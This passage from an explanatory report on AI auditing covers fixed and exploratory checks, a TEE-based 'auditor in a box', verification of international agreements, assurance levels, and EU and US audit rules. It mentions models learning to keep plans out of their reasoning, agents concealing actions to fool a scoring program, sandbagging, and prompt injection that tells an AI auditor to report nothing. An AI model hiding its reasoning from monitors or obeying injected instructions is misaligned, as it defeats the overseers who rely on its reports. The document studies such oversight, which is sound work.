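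However, a check can show only that one process follows a rule, and the company could still be breaking the rule elsewhere. The auditor's wide access during her visits partly helps with this, but a company that wanted to cheat could move the forbidden work to another system the day after she left. Records of chip use would make this harder, because undeclared projects would show up as computing that the company can't explain. Brundage and colleagues recommend such records but warn that they are technically difficult to keep well.

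Fixed checks can also go out of date without any cheating. A company may change a model's hidden instructions, a filter setting or the tools it can use, after which an earlier result may no longer describe the service. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit covers a company's best-known product and misses a riskier model. For example, a weekly check on ChatGPT would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from an internal model.

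One proposal is to time each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, investigate after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated tools to monitor a model's behaviour continuously.

### A worked example: training on reasoning text

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company trains its model on the model's reasoning text. Auditors rely on this text to see what a model is planning, but if training rewards harmless-looking reasoning, the model could learn to keep its plans out of it.

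The auditor needs to ask whether the score used in training depends on what the model's reasoning says. The obvious wording of the question is too broad. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model writes its reasoning and a final answer, and a program scores the answer. Training then makes the whole attempt, including the reasoning, more or less likely, so even a company that scored only the final answer would have to say yes. The auditor may realise that she needs the narrower wording only after studying how the company trains its models.

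| Part of the check | What the parties might agree |
|---|---|
| "Reasoning text" | Everything the model writes before its final answer, including notes it saves in files |
| "Train on" | A program that calculates a reward or penalty receives some of this text |
| Coverage | Every reinforcement learning run above a certain size, including runs for internal models |
| Data | Full transcripts, the code of the scoring programs, and logs of what those programs received |
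| Test | Whether 30 or more consecutive words of reasoning appear in a scoring program's input but not in the user's question or the final answer |
| Output | Yes or no, once a week |

This check would catch an accident, such as a software bug that sends the reasoning to the scoring program along with the answer. A determined company could evade it by scoring another model's summary of the reasoning, so that no long passage matches. It could also throw out attempts with suspicious reasoning and train only on the rest, without ever sending the reasoning to the scoring program. Or it could train the model on chips whose logs don't reach the check.

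An AI classifier might recognise the summaries, and a second check could examine how the company selects attempts. But the auditor has to think of these possibilities first, so she needs to return repeatedly.

Even a good check will produce false alarms. If it wrongly returns yes in 1% of weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weekly runs is 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41%. Twenty such checks would produce about ten false alarms a year. The weekly error rate would have to fall to about 0.1% to reduce a single check's yearly chance to 5%. Rerunning the same program on the same data wouldn't help, because it would probably make the same mistake.

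Repetition helps to catch lasting violations. If a check has a 50% chance of detecting a violation each week, and the weeks are independent, the violation has about a 6% chance of going undetected for four weeks. But a company that scores summaries will pass the word-matching test every week, so repeating the test won't catch it.

### An auditor in a box

In July 2026, researchers released an open-source prototype of an "auditor in a box", a language model running inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Anyone can download the model's weights, so both parties can examine it beforehand. The two parties write and sign a plan that lists the data each will supply, the steps the TEE will carry out and the results it will release. Some steps are ordinary code, and others are instructions to a named language model. An attestation shows that the TEE ran the signed plan.

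In the demonstration, a user uploads her chatbot conversations, and an AI company may ask what share of them concern work. The box first checks the question against the agreed policy and rejects it if it is out of scope. The language model then sorts the conversations, and further steps check the results for personal details and small groups that might identify someone. The company receives only the totals. For a more sensitive question, the plan could limit the output to a single bit.

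The designers also propose using the box for safety monitoring. Some customers insist that an AI company keep no record of their conversations, so the company can only check each request in isolation and may miss a dangerous project split into many innocent-looking requests. Under the proposal, the company would store encrypted conversations that only the box could decrypt. A small change to the instructions could turn a search for bioweapons into a search for political opinions, and the scope check protects customers against this.

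**How freely the AI can explore.** The prototype's language model can interpret whatever it reads, but it follows steps the parties fixed beforehand. A more ambitious plan could give an AI agent one broad task, such as "find out whether any agents concealed their actions", and let it choose its own searches. Such an agent might have followed the same evidence that led METR's investigators to the altered records at OpenAI. But a one-bit answer of "yes" would not have shown that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program rather than people.

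The parties could allow a slightly longer answer. Four bits can distinguish 16 results, and one of these could mean "something serious that is not on this list". That answer could entitle a human auditor to visit. The AI's exploration would then lead to new questions, although the company might want a limit on how often the box could trigger a visit.

The box may flag something by mistake, so the prototype's design includes an appeals process. The flagged party can correct a small error in the data and run the check again, or propose a second question whose answer would explain the flag. For example, the answer might show that a flagged name is an internal product name, not a public figure. The box runs these appeals under signed instructions, so neither side can use them to extract extra information.

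The designers reason that if a flag is wrong, some evidence must exist to show it. This seems too optimistic, because a company may have lost the record that would clear it. A guilty company might also find an innocent-looking edit that makes the flag disappear. To discourage this, the box would record accepted and rejected appeals in a public log, where a long run of rejections would look suspicious. Appeals also don't help with violations that the box misses, because nobody appeals against a clean result.

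**Tricking the AI auditor.** A company could hide instructions in its data that tell the language model to report nothing wrong. This attack, called prompt injection, is a particular danger here because the company can rehearse on its own copy of the model until the attack works. The designers suggest listing several models in the plan and choosing one at random for each run. An attack that works on only one of four models has a 25% chance of succeeding once and a 0.4% chance of succeeding four weeks in a row. An attack that works on all four would defeat this defence. Each side could also add a secret filter for such attacks, as long as the filter can't alter the data or send much of it out.

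The designers list many other weaknesses. In the demonstration, anyone can sign in as both parties and read both sides' data, and the box may lose plans and data when it restarts. Nobody who wants to defeat the system has tested it. Writing a plan that both parties understand is hard, and the tools for it are unfinished. Even a capable model may lack the information to answer a question, such as how a company's software assigns work to its chips. The whole scheme also depends on the security of the hardware.

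### Auditors for agreements between rival states

Baker and colleagues divide verification of an international AI agreement into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses. To check a declared model, rival states could use hard-coded tests, human auditors or AI auditors.

| Examiner | Can it follow up an odd result? | Main worry for the inspected state | Main worry for the inspecting state |
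|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded test | No | A hidden function in the test's code | The other side can prepare for the test |
| Human auditor | Yes | She will remember secrets | Her hosts may mislead or obstruct her |
| AI auditor in a sealed machine | Yes, if the plan allows it | The machine may leak | Hidden instructions in the data may trick it |

The main advantage of an AI auditor is that both states can watch the machine being erased after the inspection, whereas a human inspector can't forget what she saw. But both states would have to trust the same model. One might suspect that the model's developer had planted a backdoor, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are infeasible to find. A hard-coded test is much easier to inspect line by line, so the states might start with one and allow an AI auditor only for agreed follow-up questions.

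None of these examiners would find a secret data centre by studying declared models. Baker and colleagues therefore describe six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. If each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time. The true miss rate would probably be higher, because a state that can silence its engineers may also be able to tamper with its data centres.

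The chip features, intercepting devices and sensors mostly compare a data centre's activity with what the state has declared. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around these hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Staff can reveal things that inspectors didn't know to ask about, and interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses loyal staff and threatens the others. Baker and colleagues also want the whistleblower programmes to be narrowly scoped and confidential, which would protect state secrets but might exclude some unexpected warnings.

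### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system through an API, including its raw reasoning, and some internal information | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
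| AAL-2 | Months or more | Some model internals, training logs, incident records and staff from several departments | Problems outside the sampled areas, and secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, with authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating |

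They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

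Auditors at every level would have some freedom to explore, because Brundage and colleagues want them to choose their methods and adjust the scope as issues emerge. But they would gain authority to examine any area of concern only at AAL-3. AAL-4, the most demanding level, adds some of the strictest fixed checks, such as hardware attestation, so it uses both approaches. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out audits and would benefit if companies adopted the scheme. Their lists of what each level could miss are still useful, especially the warning that an AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what a company tells her without verifying it.

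### European rules and the case for deeper access

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives regulators power to explore. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the company's documents don't settle the question. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, but it must state the purpose of each request.

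The EU's code of practice mostly concerns evaluations that companies arrange themselves, and it largely leaves open how to balance fixed and exploratory work. Under the code, "appropriate" access can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match each phrase to a level of access.

| Access level | Phrase in the code | Access to the model | Information about it |
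|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Outputs, raw reasoning, and versions from different stages of training | Topics excluded from the training data, and statements about internal test results |
| AL2 | The state of the art | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, and word probabilities | Also detailed descriptions of the company's own tests |
| AL3 | More innovative | Also all activations and gradients | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data |

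All three levels allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum under the code. They think AL2 is clearly feasible for companies, because existing safeguards can control most of the security risk. They suggest AL2 for models with significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when a decision to release a model depends on the results.

Their case for more than black-box access rests partly on the code's aims that evaluators should bring out a model's full abilities, detect sandbagging, and test its safeguards against attack. The fine-tuning experiments support this case, since further training recovered dangerous knowledge that the best prompts had missed. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the benefits there were still unproven.

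Their levels are also only one reading of the code, which they admit is open to interpretation. And a company could grant AL3 access but limit the evaluator to a fixed list of tests.

### US rules and the White House Accord

The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary government review before a model's release and classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. The benchmarks use fixed but secret questions. The review could leave more room for exploration if companies let officials follow up unexpected results.

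Three states have begun to write rules for auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from a group that campaigns for such laws, describes the measures they passed in 2026:

- **Illinois** requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules for access and publication. Developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor could use the plan as a list of claims to test, but if she did nothing more, she would miss any risk that the company had left out.
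- **California** will bring experts and industry together to develop standards, and will ban unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits. The laws therefore settle who may audit before they settle how freely auditors may explore.
- **Virginia** has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing system. Its law leaves both questions open for now.

The most immediate deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading companies signed in September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to oversee the process. The accord creates no legal duties.

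The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they know which standards the controls have to meet. They could use that time to point out risks the standards should cover. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm that helps design a company's controls may not judge them objectively afterwards.

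Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, also objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires. A company could keep its promise under the accord either by hiring a firm to work through a short checklist or by letting evaluators explore its systems for months.

Anthropic has chosen something closer to the second approach. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

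More than 100 researchers and other specialists had already proposed stricter terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings. They also want companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it easier to notice when one had accepted too narrow a scope.

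The accord leaves such terms to each company and its auditor. It also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*).
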